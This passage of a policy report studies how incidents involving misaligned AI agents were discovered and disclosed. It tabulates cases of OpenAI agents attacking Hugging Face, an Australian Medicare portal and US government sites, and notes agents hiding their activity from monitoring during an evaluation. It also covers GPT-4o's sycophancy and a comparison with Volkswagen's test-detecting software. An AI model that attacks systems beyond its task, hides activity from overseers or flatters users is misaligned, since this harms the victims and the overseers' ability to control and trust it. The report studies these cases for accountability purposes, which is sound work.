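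Cable and colleagues told the department on 25 September, 100 days later. The department then checked its systems and found no sign of an effect, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites*. A failed attack may leave no damage for the target to notice, and this one was discovered only because the agents sent their requests through a Portuguese web archive that kept copies. OpenAI confirmed separate incidents involving the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, but was still investigating this one.

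With only the archives and not the agents' reasoning, Cable and colleagues could not explain one series of odd requests. They also found failed attempts against Canada's national library and archives that resembled the activity of OpenAI's agents, but did not confidently attribute them to the company.

AISI didn't have these difficulties when agents in its July cyber test acted against real people, an incident it disclosed in August. It had chosen the models and run the test, so it could say how many such actions each model had taken. An outsider that runs the agents can keep the same kind of records as a developer and use them to work out which model did what, without relying on the developer.

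### Harms that users and families noticed

Users can notice a harm before the developer does when it appears in their conversations. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025, and over the weekend users posted examples of the model flattering them excessively and praising bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. It admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that some of its expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but that it had released the update anyway because its other measures looked good. None of its release tests specifically measured sycophancy.

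The users could tell which product had the problem because they were using it, but they needed OpenAI to explain the cause. OpenAI traced it partly to new reward signals in the model's training.

Problems in private conversations are harder for outsiders to discover. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents discovered his long conversations with ChatGPT only after his death. Their lawsuit alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death. If the allegation is true, the company's software detected the danger while he was alive and his family was unaware of it.

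### The dates side by side

The table covers the incidents for which the dates are clearest. The delays in brackets run from the start of each incident.

| Incident and start | First to notice | Who traced it to a developer or model | Developer knew | Those affected knew | Public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack, 11 July 2026 | Hugging Face | OpenAI | 20 July (9 days) | By 16 July (5 days) | Attack: 16 July (5 days). OpenAI's role: 21 July (10 days) |
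| Medicare portal, 19 June 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI | By 12 August (54 days) | 11 September (84 days) | Late September (about 14 weeks) |
| Anthropic's tests, from April 2026 | Unclear | Anthropic | By 30 July | Unclear | 30 July (3 to 4 months) |
| Google's test, May 2026 | Unclear | Google | By September | Unclear | September (3 to 5 months) |
| DseWiki posts, 24 May 2026 | Wiki moderator | Von Arx and colleagues | Weeks before 4 September, perhaps in June | 2 June, as spam (9 days) | 4 September (103 days) |
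| Education Department website, 17 June 2026 | Cable and colleagues | Cable and colleagues, provisionally | By 25 September | By 25 September (100 days) | 25 September (100 days) |
| AISI's cyber test, July 2026 | AISI | AISI | Unclear | Unclear | August (within weeks) |
| GPT-4o flattery, 25 April 2025 | Users | Users | By 27 April (2 days) | Within 2 days | Within 2 days |

Victims and users noticed quickly when the harm was large or easy to see. Hugging Face detected a major intrusion within days, and a volunteer with no special tools spotted the wiki posts in nine days. Services Australia and the Education Department missed activity that was brief or unsuccessful and did no obvious damage.

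Attributing the incidents depended on records. OpenAI had records for the Hugging Face and Medicare incidents, and AISI had them for its own test. The researchers who studied the wiki and the government websites didn't need the developer's logs because the agents had left unusually revealing traces on public sites. Agents that communicated only inside a company's network would leave no such traces for outsiders to find.

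The developer did not necessarily know what was in its own records. OpenAI had held the evidence of the Medicare breach for eight weeks before anyone found it. Reading such records is also expensive. OpenAI said in October that it was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data, using around 7,000 specialised chips. Few outsiders could have paid to search the data if OpenAI had handed it all over.

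### Finding out without the company's consent

Employees can reveal what a company has not announced. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the right-to-warn letter, told The New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without the approval of a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft denied this but later confirmed it. His claim was useful because it was specific enough that Microsoft could check it and reporters could press the company about it.

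General warnings are harder to use when they don't describe a particular incident. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, wrote in September 2026 that AI "will kill us all", according to CNN's *Rogue OpenAI agents targeted three separate US government websites*. Readers may give weight to his judgement because he worked at Anthropic, but his warning doesn't tell them what went wrong in any specific case.

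Leaks to the press can show what happened inside a company after an incident. The public learned only through leaks that OpenAI officials had known about the German wiki for weeks. Digital Trends also relays claims by unnamed insiders that colleagues, including legal advisers, resisted investigators who wanted a broader inquiry. OpenAI denies that its legal team discouraged the investigation. Readers cannot tell which account is right because neither side has published the records.

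Courts can compel companies to produce such records. In January 2026, Reuters reported on internal Meta messages that New Mexico's attorney general had obtained through discovery, in which each side in a lawsuit must hand over relevant documents. The messages showed that safety staff had objected in early 2024 to romantic chatbot companions for minors. Meta said the state had quoted the messages selectively. The documents were much better evidence than an anonymous account, but the public saw them about two years after the staff objected, and only because a state had sued.

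Prosecutors and regulators may eventually obtain similar material about the Hugging Face attack. Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, and that other states asked the company to preserve internal documents.

Parliaments can move faster. Australia's inquiry questioned Kwon on 6 October, less than two weeks after the prime minister announced the Medicare breach. On 23 November the government tabled almost 100 pages of correspondence at the request of Senator Fatima Payman. The correspondence revealed the unread email and the government's worry that OpenAI would announce the breach first. Most of the pages came from the government's own files, so they showed more about the government than about OpenAI. Sam Altman declined to appear, and the inquiry had to rely largely on Kwon's answers about what happened inside the company.

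### What California's law requires

Branch (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, complained that developers largely decide for themselves how to disclose incidents. California's SB 53 is one of the few laws that limit this freedom. As enacted in 2025, it requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

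The definition covers four kinds of event:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury,
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm,
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury, or
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

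The last kind doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour. Broadly, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

According to Goyal and colleagues, the Hugging Face attack did not trigger the duty to report. Nobody died or was injured, and there is no suggestion of damage on that scale. The deception clause comes closest to applying, because the agents hid their activity, but they did so during an evaluation. A lawyer might argue that the clause still applies because OpenAI had designed the evaluation to measure hacking skill, not to see whether agents would evade its monitoring, and because the attack hit real servers. The lawyer would also have to show that the attack demonstrated a materially greater catastrophic risk. It should not take such a careful argument to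 make an attack reportable when OpenAI itself called it unprecedented.

A wider definition would have made little difference to the timing in that case, because OpenAI went public the day after it made the connection. It could have helped more with the Medicare breach, which OpenAI would have had to report by 27 August at the latest, two weeks before it emailed Services Australia. But the 15-day deadline runs only from when a developer discovers an incident, so the breach would still have gone unnoticed for eight weeks. The report would also have gone to a Californian office, not to the agency with the vulnerable portal, and such reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

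A law would have helped Services Australia sooner only if it had required developers to search their agents' records and tell those affected directly. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting, which the government is considering. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said the company would already notify the authorities within days of detecting a misaligned agent. Supporting a law is easy before anyone has defined which incidents it covers, and SB 53 shows how much a law's effect depends on that definition.

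### The incidents nobody disclosed

The table contains only incidents that somebody disclosed. OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving misaligned agents, but the public can name only a small share of those organisations. OpenAI's review goes back only to November 2025, so it will not find earlier incidents.

The table makes delays look shorter than they are because it includes only incidents that someone has found. A breach from May that is still undiscovered already has a longer delay than most of those listed, but it is missing from the table. The table probably also overstates how often victims notice attacks, since nobody reports an attack that neither the victim nor the developer detects.

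The table is also not a fair way to compare companies. OpenAI appears in it most often, perhaps because its agents misbehaved more, but perhaps because it searched harder after July or its agents left more recognisable traces. Anthropic told the inquiry that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no unauthorised activity on Australian government systems, but outsiders cannot check that search. They know even less about a company that has announced neither an incident nor a search, because it may have had no incidents, failed to look for them, or found some and kept quiet. Google might still be keeping quiet about its test in May if a newspaper had not asked about it.

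## How other industries and the law treat hidden knowledge of risk

Companies were hiding the dangers of their products long before AI models existed. Some cases are old enough that outsiders have read the companies' files and can compare what a company knew with what everyone else knew at the time. Courts have also had to decide when silence about a danger is unlawful, and which side should lose when evidence is missing.

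### Diesel cars, cigarettes and asbestos

From late 2008, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised official emissions tests and ran the pollution controls properly only during them. An AI model that behaves well because it has recognised a test creates the same problem for testers, though Volkswagen's engineers deliberately programmed the software to do this.

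Researchers at West Virginia University found the excess emissions by fitting cars with portable instruments and driving them on ordinary roads. Their results, from May 2014, showed a Volkswagen Jetta emitting 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and a Passat 5 to 20 times, although both cars had passed laboratory tests.

The university's road tests found the excess emissions but could not show their cause. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars in December 2014, but California's air regulator kept testing and found that emissions were still too high. Volkswagen admitted what the software did in September 2015, and only because regulators were refusing to approve its 2016 diesel models for sale without an explanation.

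Independent medical researchers found the main danger of cigarettes. In 1950 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill, both British, compared 649 men with lung cancer to 649 male patients with other diseases. Only 2 of the men with lung cancer were non-smokers, versus 27 of the others. The study needed hospital patients and a questionnaire, so no tobacco company could have stopped it.

The companies' knowledge about addiction stayed hidden for longer. A lawyer at the American cigarette maker Brown & Williamson wrote in a 1963 internal memo that nicotine was addictive. The US Surgeon General publicly reached the same conclusion in 1988. The memo became public in 1994, when someone leaked thousands of the company's documents.

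In 1930, a British government study found scarred lungs in about a quarter of 363 asbestos workers. Five years later, the president of one American asbestos company wrote to another company's lawyer that the less said about asbestos, the better. Asbestos companies also paid for animal research on condition that they could decide what to publish, and the report that appeared in 1951 left out tumours found in mice. Irving Selikoff, a New York doctor, avoided relying on the companies by using a union's membership records. He and his colleagues reported in 1964 that 45 of 632 insulation workers had died of cancer of the lung or its lining, compared with about 7 expected deaths.

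| Product | Could outsiders get it and test it? | Was the harm visible? | How long did discovery take? | What did company records add? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen diesels | Yes, with a car and portable instruments | No, the gases had to be measured | Over 5 years from first sales to the road tests, then 16 months to the admission | The cause |
| Cigarettes | Yes, and they could study smokers | The cancers were, but they appeared decades after people started smoking | Decades of mass smoking before the 1950 studies, then 44 years before the leak | What companies knew about addiction |
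| Asbestos | Yes, but they also needed workers' health records | The illness was, often 20 years or more after exposure | Scarring by 1930, cancer in insulation workers by 1964, the letters in 1977 | Early knowledge, and the results left out of the 1951 report |

In all three cases, outsiders could find the danger because the product was in public use, so they could measure it or count the people it had hurt. Outsiders are in a similar position with a released AI model, but not with one the developer keeps internal.

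The delays vary mostly with how quickly the harm appears. Hugging Face noticed a break-in within days, but the effects of talking to a chatbot for years could take as long to appear as a disease, and by then the company may have withdrawn the model responsible. The comparison omits cases that nobody discovered, as with the AI incidents.

### Four ways to keep a risk out of sight

Ezell and Bucknall (2025), in *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, draw on the history of the tobacco, drug and chemical industries to describe four kinds of practice that get in the way of knowledge about risk. A company can

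- influence what research people do and how they do it (information generation),
- control who sees the results, inside the company and outside it (information visibility),
- shape how people interpret the evidence and how far they trust it (perceived credibility), or
- avoid or limit its own recognition of a risk (information acknowledgment).

Ezell and Bucknall say AI developers may have incentives to prevent, hide or distort information about risk. Whether developers have acted on those incentives varies across the four practices.

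The record shows most clearly that AI companies control what outsiders see. OpenAI let METR and Redwood publish only a broad summary of their study of its monitoring system, and Google did not disclose that its model had hacked three companies until a newspaper asked. There is rarely evidence that companies used this control to hide a danger, and withholding information can be reasonable. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a forum post, accepts that companies should sometimes keep safety research secret because others could misuse it, and asks for better ways to tell these cases from "unjustified hoarding".

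There is also some evidence that companies have failed to acknowledge risks. In internal messages, Meta's safety staff objected to romantic chatbots for minors. These messages resemble the tobacco papers more than any other AI evidence does, although Meta says New Mexico quoted them selectively. OpenAI staff let an evaluation continue after the June alert, but this looks more like a failure to connect warnings than a refusal to admit a risk.

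The evidence is weaker on how developers affect which knowledge of risk gets produced. Developers influence which questions outsiders can study, as OpenAI did when it narrowed METR's assignment. One of Reuel and colleagues' interviewees also suggested that commercial needs often determine which evaluations are run. The most worrying possibility is that a frontier developer would drop a test because it feared the result, but there is no well-documented case of this.

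Developers also shape how credible the evidence looks when they choose which benchmarks to publish, as DeepSeek did for V4 Pro. Tobacco companies went much further, spending decades paying for research that made well-established findings look doubtful. No comparable campaign by AI developers is publicly known. This is only mildly reassuring, because the tobacco companies' internal papers took decades to become public.

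### Silence and concealment

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarises the American law of injuries in its *Restatement (Second) of Torts*. The Restatement is not itself law, but courts often follow it. Under Section 551, people who stay silent about a fact that matters to a business transaction are liable only if they had a duty to disclose it, for example because the other party was entitled to trust them, or because something they had already said would mislead without the missing fact.

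Section 550 is stricter about active concealment. If one party to a transaction intentionally prevents the other from learning something important, it is liable for the financial loss as if it had lied, whether or not it had a duty to speak. In a case before the Supreme Court of California, a seller's agent had a house refinished and repainted, which hid structural defects that a careful buyer might otherwise have noticed. The court held that failing to reveal the defects was fraud.

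California also recognises exclusive knowledge as a reason to require disclosure. The Judicial Council of California's model jury instruction, *CACI No. 1901. Concealment* (2025), covers defendants who intentionally kept quiet about facts that only they knew and the plaintiff could not have discovered, and defendants who prevented the plaintiff from discovering facts. This sounds much like the public's dependence on AI developers, but the plaintiff must also prove that the defendant intended to deceive them, that they would have behaved differently had they known, and that the concealment harmed them. Unless the defendant already had a legal duty to look after the plaintiff's interests, the two must usually have had some transaction with each other.

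*LiMandri v. Judkins* (1997), which lawyers often cite for the exclusive-knowledge rule, shows how much the transaction matters. LiMandri was the lawyer in a lawsuit for a couple who had taken out a loan and promised the lender a claim on whatever they won. Judkins, who acted for the lender, asked LiMandri what the case might settle for and how his fees worked, but did not mention the lender's claim. LiMandri learned of it when Judkins filed a notice of the claim in March 1992.

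The court quoted *Heliotis v. Schuman* (1986), which lists four circumstances in which silence can be fraud. One of them is exclusive knowledge. The court held that none of the four applied. Judkins knew something important that LiMandri did not, but the two had made no deal with each other.

Plaintiffs have also had trouble holding a defendant liable for nondisclosure when they had no sufficient relationship or transaction with it. In *Kovich v. Paseo del Mar*, a home buyer sued a homeowners' association for not disclosing what it knew about the property. The court held that the duty to inform the buyer lay with the seller, not the association. The Judicial Council of California also cites a 2017 case in which the maker of a medical device knew that it could injure patients. The jury could find the maker's warnings inadequate under product liability law, but the warnings were not fraudulent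 half-truths without a sufficient relationship or transaction between the maker and the plaintiff.

Someone who pays for ChatGPT has a transaction with OpenAI, so they might be able to use these rules if, for example, OpenAI had told customers about a model's good test results and intentionally left out bad ones that would have changed their view of the model. A hospital that an AI agent breaks into has usually had no dealings with the agent's developer, and neither has a citizen worried about an internal model.

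### Keeping help away

Sections 326 and 327 of the Restatement fit better in one way, because they don't require dealings between the parties. Under section 326, anyone who intentionally prevents another person from giving aid that a third person needs to avoid physical harm is liable for the resulting harm. Section 327 extends this to anyone who negligently prevents the aid, if they knew or had reason to know that someone was giving it or was ready to give it.

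A California appeal court relied on similar reasoning in *Soldano v. O'Daniels* (1983). Someone was threatening a man in a bar, and a customer went to another bar across the road and asked the bartender to call the police or let him use the phone. The bartender refused both, and the man was shot dead. The court let the victim's son sue the second bar. It thought the bartender should have made the call or allowed it, which would have been almost no trouble for him, though it did not expect him to go and intervene.

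A developer that closes a researcher's account is a little like the bartender, because it also refuses the use of something it owns. But the man in the bar was in immediate danger, and everyone knew what help he needed. A researcher looking for faults that may not exist is not clearly giving anyone necessary aid. Providing access to a model with its safeguards off is also much more expensive and dangerous than allowing a phone call. The rule would fit better if people were already in physical danger from an AI agent and the developer stopped someone from warning them.

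### A drowning without witnesses

Sometimes a company's failure both makes an accident more likely and removes the evidence of what happened. California's highest court dealt with such a case in *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (Tobriner, 1970).

Morris Haft and his five-year-old son Mark drowned in a motel pool in Palm Springs in June 1961. Another guest had seen them playing on rubber rafts, and more than half an hour later he found their bodies at the deep end. Nobody had seen what happened in between. The law required the motel to provide a lifeguard or post a sign saying there was none, and the motel had done neither. The pool also had no depth markings or long rescue poles.

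The motel had plainly broken the law, but the family also had to prove that this had caused the deaths. The jury found for the motel. The court unanimously overturned the verdict, in four steps:

1. The motel was negligent, because it had broken a safety law that was meant to prevent this kind of accident.
2. The known facts strongly suggested that a competent lifeguard would have saved the father and son.
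3. A lifeguard also serves as a witness, so the motel had deprived the family of evidence as well as protection.
4. The missing evidence was a foreseeable result of the motel's own negligence, so the motel now had to prove that the lack of a lifeguard had *not* caused the deaths.

The family did not win outright. The court ordered a new trial, in which the motel would have a chance to meet this burden.

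Tobriner compared the motel to the hunters in *Summers v. Tice* (1948), in which two men carelessly fired at the same time and hit a third. The victim could not show whose shot had injured him, so each hunter had to prove that the shot was not his. The motel was more to blame for the missing evidence than the hunters were, because their shots happened to coincide, whereas anyone could have foreseen that without a lifeguard there might be no one to see an accident.

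Monitoring AI agents, like employing a lifeguard, can both prevent harm and provide a record of what happened. Suppose a law required developers to monitor their internal agents, a company failed to do so, and one of its agents apparently injured someone. A court that followed *Haft* could make the company prove that proper monitoring would not have prevented the injury. But if the company had no legal or other duty to monitor its agents, it would not have breached one. The victim would also still need facts suggesting that monitoring would have helped.

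### Paying for lost evidence

For centuries, the law has penalised people for destroying evidence. *Liability for Uncertainty* (Porat and Stein, 1997) cites an English case from 1722 in which a goldsmith kept a jewel from someone else's ring. Because he did not produce the jewel, the court told the jury to assume it was as valuable as such a jewel could be.

Porat and Stein consider such rules too narrow because they usually cover only the deliberate destruction of physical evidence. They propose that anyone who negligently makes a case harder to prove should be liable for "evidential damage", even if no evidence is destroyed. In the hunters' case, the shot that missed caused such damage by adding a second possible explanation for the wound.

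One of their examples shows how a court could put a price on lost evidence. A patient needs urgent surgery that would give him a 75% chance of recovery. His doctors negligently delay it, which reduces his chance to 25%, and he does not recover. Nobody can tell whether he would have recovered without the delay.

Out of 100 such patients, 25 would not have recovered even with prompt surgery. With the delay, 75 do not recover, so the delay is responsible for the other 50. The chance that it is responsible for this patient's condition is therefore

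50 ÷ 75 ≈ 67%

Porat and Stein would have the doctors pay 67% of the patient's loss. A court that compensated him only for the increase in risk would award 50%. In the English case behind their example, the House of Lords did not accept the increased risk as damage. In other cases, Porat and Stein would shift the burden of proof to the party responsible for the uncertainty, as the court did in *Haft*.

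A legal remedy for evidential damage is mostly a proposal. Stein (2014), in *Evidential Damage*, was still urging American courts to develop a systematic one 17 years later. Such a remedy would be useful after an AI incident if the developer had negligently deleted its logs, or had mixed up the records of several models so that nobody could tell which one caused the harm. But under the proposal, a claim for evidential damage always accompanies a claim for some other harm, so people who just don't know whether a model is dangerous could not bring one.

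### When it pays not to know

Rules that make companies liable for the risks they know about can give them a reason not to look for risks. Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, argues that American courts have given makers of toxic chemicals such a reason.

A person who sues over cancer that appeared decades after exposure to a chemical must produce scientific research showing that the chemical can cause it. The manufacturer is in the best position to do that research, but it often saves money by not testing. Any danger it finds gives its opponents the evidence they need, whereas if it doesn't test, probably nobody else will, and the claim fails for lack of evidence. Some courts protect manufacturers that did all the testing science allowed at the time, but a company can't rely on this because a jury may decide that its tests fell slightly short.

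Wagner accepts that science cannot answer some questions about a chemical, for instance because testing it on people would be unethical. She objects that courts also make victims bear the consequences of uncertainty that ordinary testing would have removed.

At the time, more than 80% of chemicals in commerce had no toxicity research. Companies had to test pesticides and drugs more extensively than most other chemicals, and enough information existed to at least partly assess the hazards of 94% of pesticides and 92% of drugs, compared with about 10% of unregulated chemicals. This fits the argument but does not prove that liability rules caused the gap. Pesticides and drugs are designed to affect living things, so companies would have had more reason to test them anyway.

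Wagner (2004) adds that regulation can have the same effect, because investigating their own harms may expose companies to more regulation. Wagner (2023) writes in *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* that many corporations have postponed or reduced their liability by controlling the research that claims against them depend on.

Some rules for AI developers apply only once the developer finds a problem, so a developer that doesn't look may never have to follow them. The reporting deadline in California's SB 53, for instance, may never start for a company that doesn't search its agents' records. Likewise, a company that has promised to pause if a test shows a dangerous ability can avoid pausing by not running the test.

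But AI developers test their models a great deal, and sometimes publish results that look bad for them, as OpenAI did with AISI's findings on GPT-6 Astra. One reason they test may be that improving and selling a model requires measuring its abilities. Wagner also limits her argument to harms that appear long after exposure, since victims of immediate harm can usually show its cause more easily. Her argument therefore applies less to a cyberattack than, for example, to the gradual effect of a flattering chatbot on someone already unwell.

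The obvious remedy is to require testing. Wagner would make manufacturers responsible for basic safety research. Lin (2010), in *Deciphering the Chemical Soup*, would treat the failure to test a chemical as a public nuisance, so a court could act before anyone was injured. Ezell and Bucknall include mandatory experiments among their seven policy options for AI. Such requirements would cover a developer that never tests its newest internal model. Concealment law cannot easily reach that developer, because it has no results to conceal.

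### Whether courts have applied these rules to AI developers

Liability for concealment usually requires a transaction, liability for preventing others from giving aid requires physical harm, and the rules on missing evidence apply only when the evidence would have helped to prove a claim. Someone who wants to know whether an unreleased model is dangerous before it hurts anyone typically meets none of these conditions.

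No well-known ruling has required an AI developer to tell the public about a risk under any of these rules. A lower court may have done so without attracting much attention, since many trial court decisions are never published. The best-known decisions on related questions involved a customer's death and an ongoing lawsuit.

In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to pursue negligence and product liability claims against Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had used its chatbot. The two sides agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court never decided whether the company was liable. Also in May 2025, a federal judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, because news publishers might need them as evidence in a copyright case. The order did not give the public a right to see those conversations.

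## Whether creating dependence makes a firm's duties heavier

A company can have moral duties that no court enforces. To see whether making the public dependent adds to those duties, imagine two AI developers, Glass and Vault. They have trained equally capable models, sell them to similar customers, and use similar filters. Each knows from its own tests that agents running on its models have a small chance each year of seriously damaging someone else's computers, and that chance is the same for both firms.

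Glass lets outsiders test its model without the filters, read the chain of thought and publish what they find. Assume for now that they do this on secure servers, so the testing adds no danger. Vault bans customers who probe its filters, hides the chain of thought, and admits evaluators only if it can approve their reports.

Both firms must take reasonable care, warn people about serious dangers they know of, and pay for the damage they cause. But Vault's silence about a danger is more dangerous, because probably nobody else will find the problem and warn people, whereas a university may well do so if Glass keeps quiet.

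This shows that dependence matters, but not that it matters who created it. To show that, we need a third firm, Summit, which is willing to let anyone test its model, though nobody outside the firm has the equipment or skill. The public depends on Summit as much as on Vault. If Vault still owes more than Summit, the reason must be how the dependence came about.

Philosophers and lawyers have published little on this question as it applies to AI. Lange (2026) comes closest in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, arguing that a developer owes users fiduciary duties when it designs an assistant to seem as if it acts for them and they come to rely on it over months. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, must put another person's interests first. These duties include candour, which requires the developer, among other things, to tell users about important changes to the assistant.

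But Lange's argument covers only users whose reliance the developer has invited, so it would not cover a hospital that an agent breaks into if the hospital had never used the assistant. The legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen have objected to broader proposals to treat digital platforms as fiduciaries, partly because the label might hinder stronger regulation.

The three arguments below don't depend on developers being fiduciaries. They rest on principles from philosophers and courts that weren't writing about AI. This report applies those principles to developers, and the philosophers and courts haven't endorsed that use.

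### The vulnerability argument

In *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), the political philosopher Robert Goodin argued that we have special responsibilities to people whose interests depend especially on what we do. Applied to Vault, the argument goes:

1. If people's important interests are especially vulnerable to what a firm does, the firm has a special responsibility to protect those interests.
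2. People exposed to Vault's model need certain facts to protect themselves, and only Vault can supply them.
3. So Vault has a special responsibility to supply those facts, or to protect these people in some other way.

This explains why Vault owes more than Glass, but it gives the same answer for Summit as for Vault. Rogers, Mackenzie and Dodds (2012), in *Why bioethics needs a concept of vulnerability*, point out that Goodin cares about what the vulnerable person needs and who can provide it, and considers the causal history of the relationship irrelevant. *The Vulnerability Principle*, a blog post about the book, gives the example of a passenger who stops breathing on a flight. The duty to help falls mainly on those who know how to resuscitate him.

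Goodin (2009), in *Against Personal Responsibility for Welfare*, defends this view with the case of a reckless driver who injures himself and an innocent driver. The reckless driver is to blame for the crash, but it is a doctor's job to treat the injured, because only she can. If the reckless driver's injuries are much worse, most people would say she should treat him first. Goodin concludes that we should worry less about who caused a problem and more about who is best able to solve it.

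According to Rogers and colleagues, the philosopher Eva Kittay disagrees and holds that causal history does matter. They add that how someone came to be vulnerable to us often affects whether it is fair to give us the responsibility, and what we should do about it. This seems right about Vault and Summit. Both firms could tell people what they know, but only Vault could also stop keeping people out. Rogers and colleagues also criticize Goodin's principle for aiming more to protect people than to help them act for themselves. If Vault told the public everything it knew, for example, people would be safer but still unable to check any of it.

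Ferguson (2015), in *Exploitation and Disadvantage*, raises the further problem that if the strong have the same duties to the weak whatever caused the weakness, the weak can take advantage of this. For example, a government could neglect its own testing institute and then demand that developers do the work. Goodin says he would want strong evidence that such incentives change behaviour before letting anyone suffer for them. That is a good answer when the weak party is a poor family, but it is less convincing for a government that plans its budget years ahead.

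Goodin's work gives a reason to end the dependence, whoever created it. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he lists four conditions that must all hold before one side can exploit another's dependence: the relationship is unequal, the weaker side needs something, it can get that thing from only one party, and that party is free to decide whether to provide it. All four hold for Vault. A legal right of access for evaluators would remove Vault's freedom to refuse, so Vault could no longer exploit the dependence in this way, even if it remained the only source of the evidence.

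### The interference argument

A second argument concerns what Vault does to people who are trying to find out for themselves:

1. People have a strong claim against anyone who stops them from protecting themselves from a serious danger, or stops others who are willing to protect them.
2. Vault stops outsiders who would otherwise investigate its model and warn the public.
3. A firm that does this must stop or, if it has a good reason to continue, make up for the lost protection.
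4. So Vault must let these outsiders work or provide a substitute.

Summit stops nobody, so this argument applies only to Vault. Philosophers discuss a similar difference using the case of a woman who jumps from a burning building towards a net that a rescuer has set up. If an enemy takes the net away and she dies, he has killed her, but a passer-by who had no net to offer has not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* has a section on these "safety net" cases.

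The example is less clear if the person who takes the net away brought it himself and nobody has jumped yet. Vault is often in this position. It built the model and pays for the servers, so it can say it is only declining to help.

Owners don't always have the right to refuse others the use of their property, though. The Supreme Court of Minnesota (1910) recounts a Vermont case, *Ploof v. Putnam*, in which a boat caught in bad weather tied up without permission at a private dock on Lake Champlain. The dock owner's representative untied it, and it drifted ashore and was damaged. The Vermont court held the owner responsible for casting off a boat that needed shelter, even if he presumably had no duty to build a dock for passing boats.

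So the interference argument is strongest when outsiders have the means to investigate and the firm takes them away, for example by closing a researcher's account halfway through a study. It is much weaker when outsiders ask for something they never had, such as the model's weights. The boat was also in immediate danger, whereas a researcher usually doesn't know whether there is any fault.

### The evidence argument

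Vault isn't a bystander who happens to own some useful evidence. It is exposing people to the risk that the evidence is about:

1. A firm that exposes others to a serious risk for its own benefit owes them good reason to believe that the risk is acceptable.
2. The firm's own word isn't good enough if it profits from the answer and nobody else can check.
3. Vault withholds evidence that others would need to check its word, although it could let somebody see it.
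4. So Vault must let somebody independent see the evidence, or accept that the remaining doubts count against it.

This argument avoids the problem of ownership. A university that owned private test results about Vault's model would not be creating the risk, so the argument would not apply to it. Summit is a harder case, because it also exposes people to a risk they can't check, and arguably should be more cautious as a result. But Summit is already open to outside scrutiny, so it can't remove the doubt that way. Vault could remove much of the doubt by allowing such scrutiny, but chooses not to.

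Porat and Stein similarly justify making people pay for evidential damage. They say that a person who loses evidence loses information she was entitled to, and with it some of her power to pursue her legal rights. Extending this argument to people who face a risk but haven't been hurt is a big step, because it requires explaining why they are entitled to the evidence.

The best explanation is that a hospital must decide now how much to spend on protecting its network, and voters must decide now what laws to support. Vault's case differs from that of drivers, who, a critic might point out, also put others at risk and don't have to open their records to everyone. Drivers have to pass a test that somebody else sets, and everyone on the road can see how they drive, while Vault sets its own test and marks it in private.

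Firms that control evidence can also influence policy. In February 2023 Microsoft announced Bing Chat, an assistant that later threatened some of its users. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) points out that Microsoft never published a report on what happened. If governments insist on evidence before they act, the firms that hold it can affect how long governments wait.

Heavier duties might also reward ignorance, since a firm that has to disclose what it knows may prefer to know less, like the chemical manufacturers that Wagner studied. But the evidence argument depends on what Vault controls, whether or not the firm has examined it. If Vault never tests its newest model and won't let anyone else test it, doubts about the model still count against Vault. Lange reaches a similar conclusion about users, arguing that a developer that could detect a pattern of harm and doesn't has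 already failed in its duty of care, regardless of what it would have done with the information.

Vault may still avoid testing if its opponents can use every bad result against it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which resulted from a workshop where participants raised this problem, says that liability protections are needed to encourage disclosure. Sensible protections would stop courts from treating the disclosure itself as an admission of fault, but would still let victims sue over the harm.

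### What outsiders could have done anyway

Vault might say it has taken nothing from outsiders, because they couldn't have tested its model properly anyway. Whether this is a good defence depends on what we compare Vault's conduct with.

We could compare the actual situation with one in which Vault didn't exist. Outsiders would then have no model to test, but they would also face no risk from one, so Vault can't cite the lack of a model in its defense without also counting the lack of risk. We could instead compare the actual situation with one in which Vault gives outsiders everything it owes them, but that assumes an answer to the question at issue.

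A better comparison is with a case in which Vault puts up no barrier but outsiders have only the money, skills and legal powers they already have. Most universities, for example, could not build a simulated network like AISI's, so they would learn little more about network attacks if Vault switched off the filters. An evaluator such as Irregular, which has its own tests ready, could learn much more. Vault is responsible for the dependence that the most capable outsiders it turned away could have removed.

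This comparison slightly understates Vault's responsibility. People don't spend years learning to test models they will never be allowed to access. A firm that has kept outsiders away from its models for long enough may be right that nobody outside has the skills to test them, but it is partly responsible for that.

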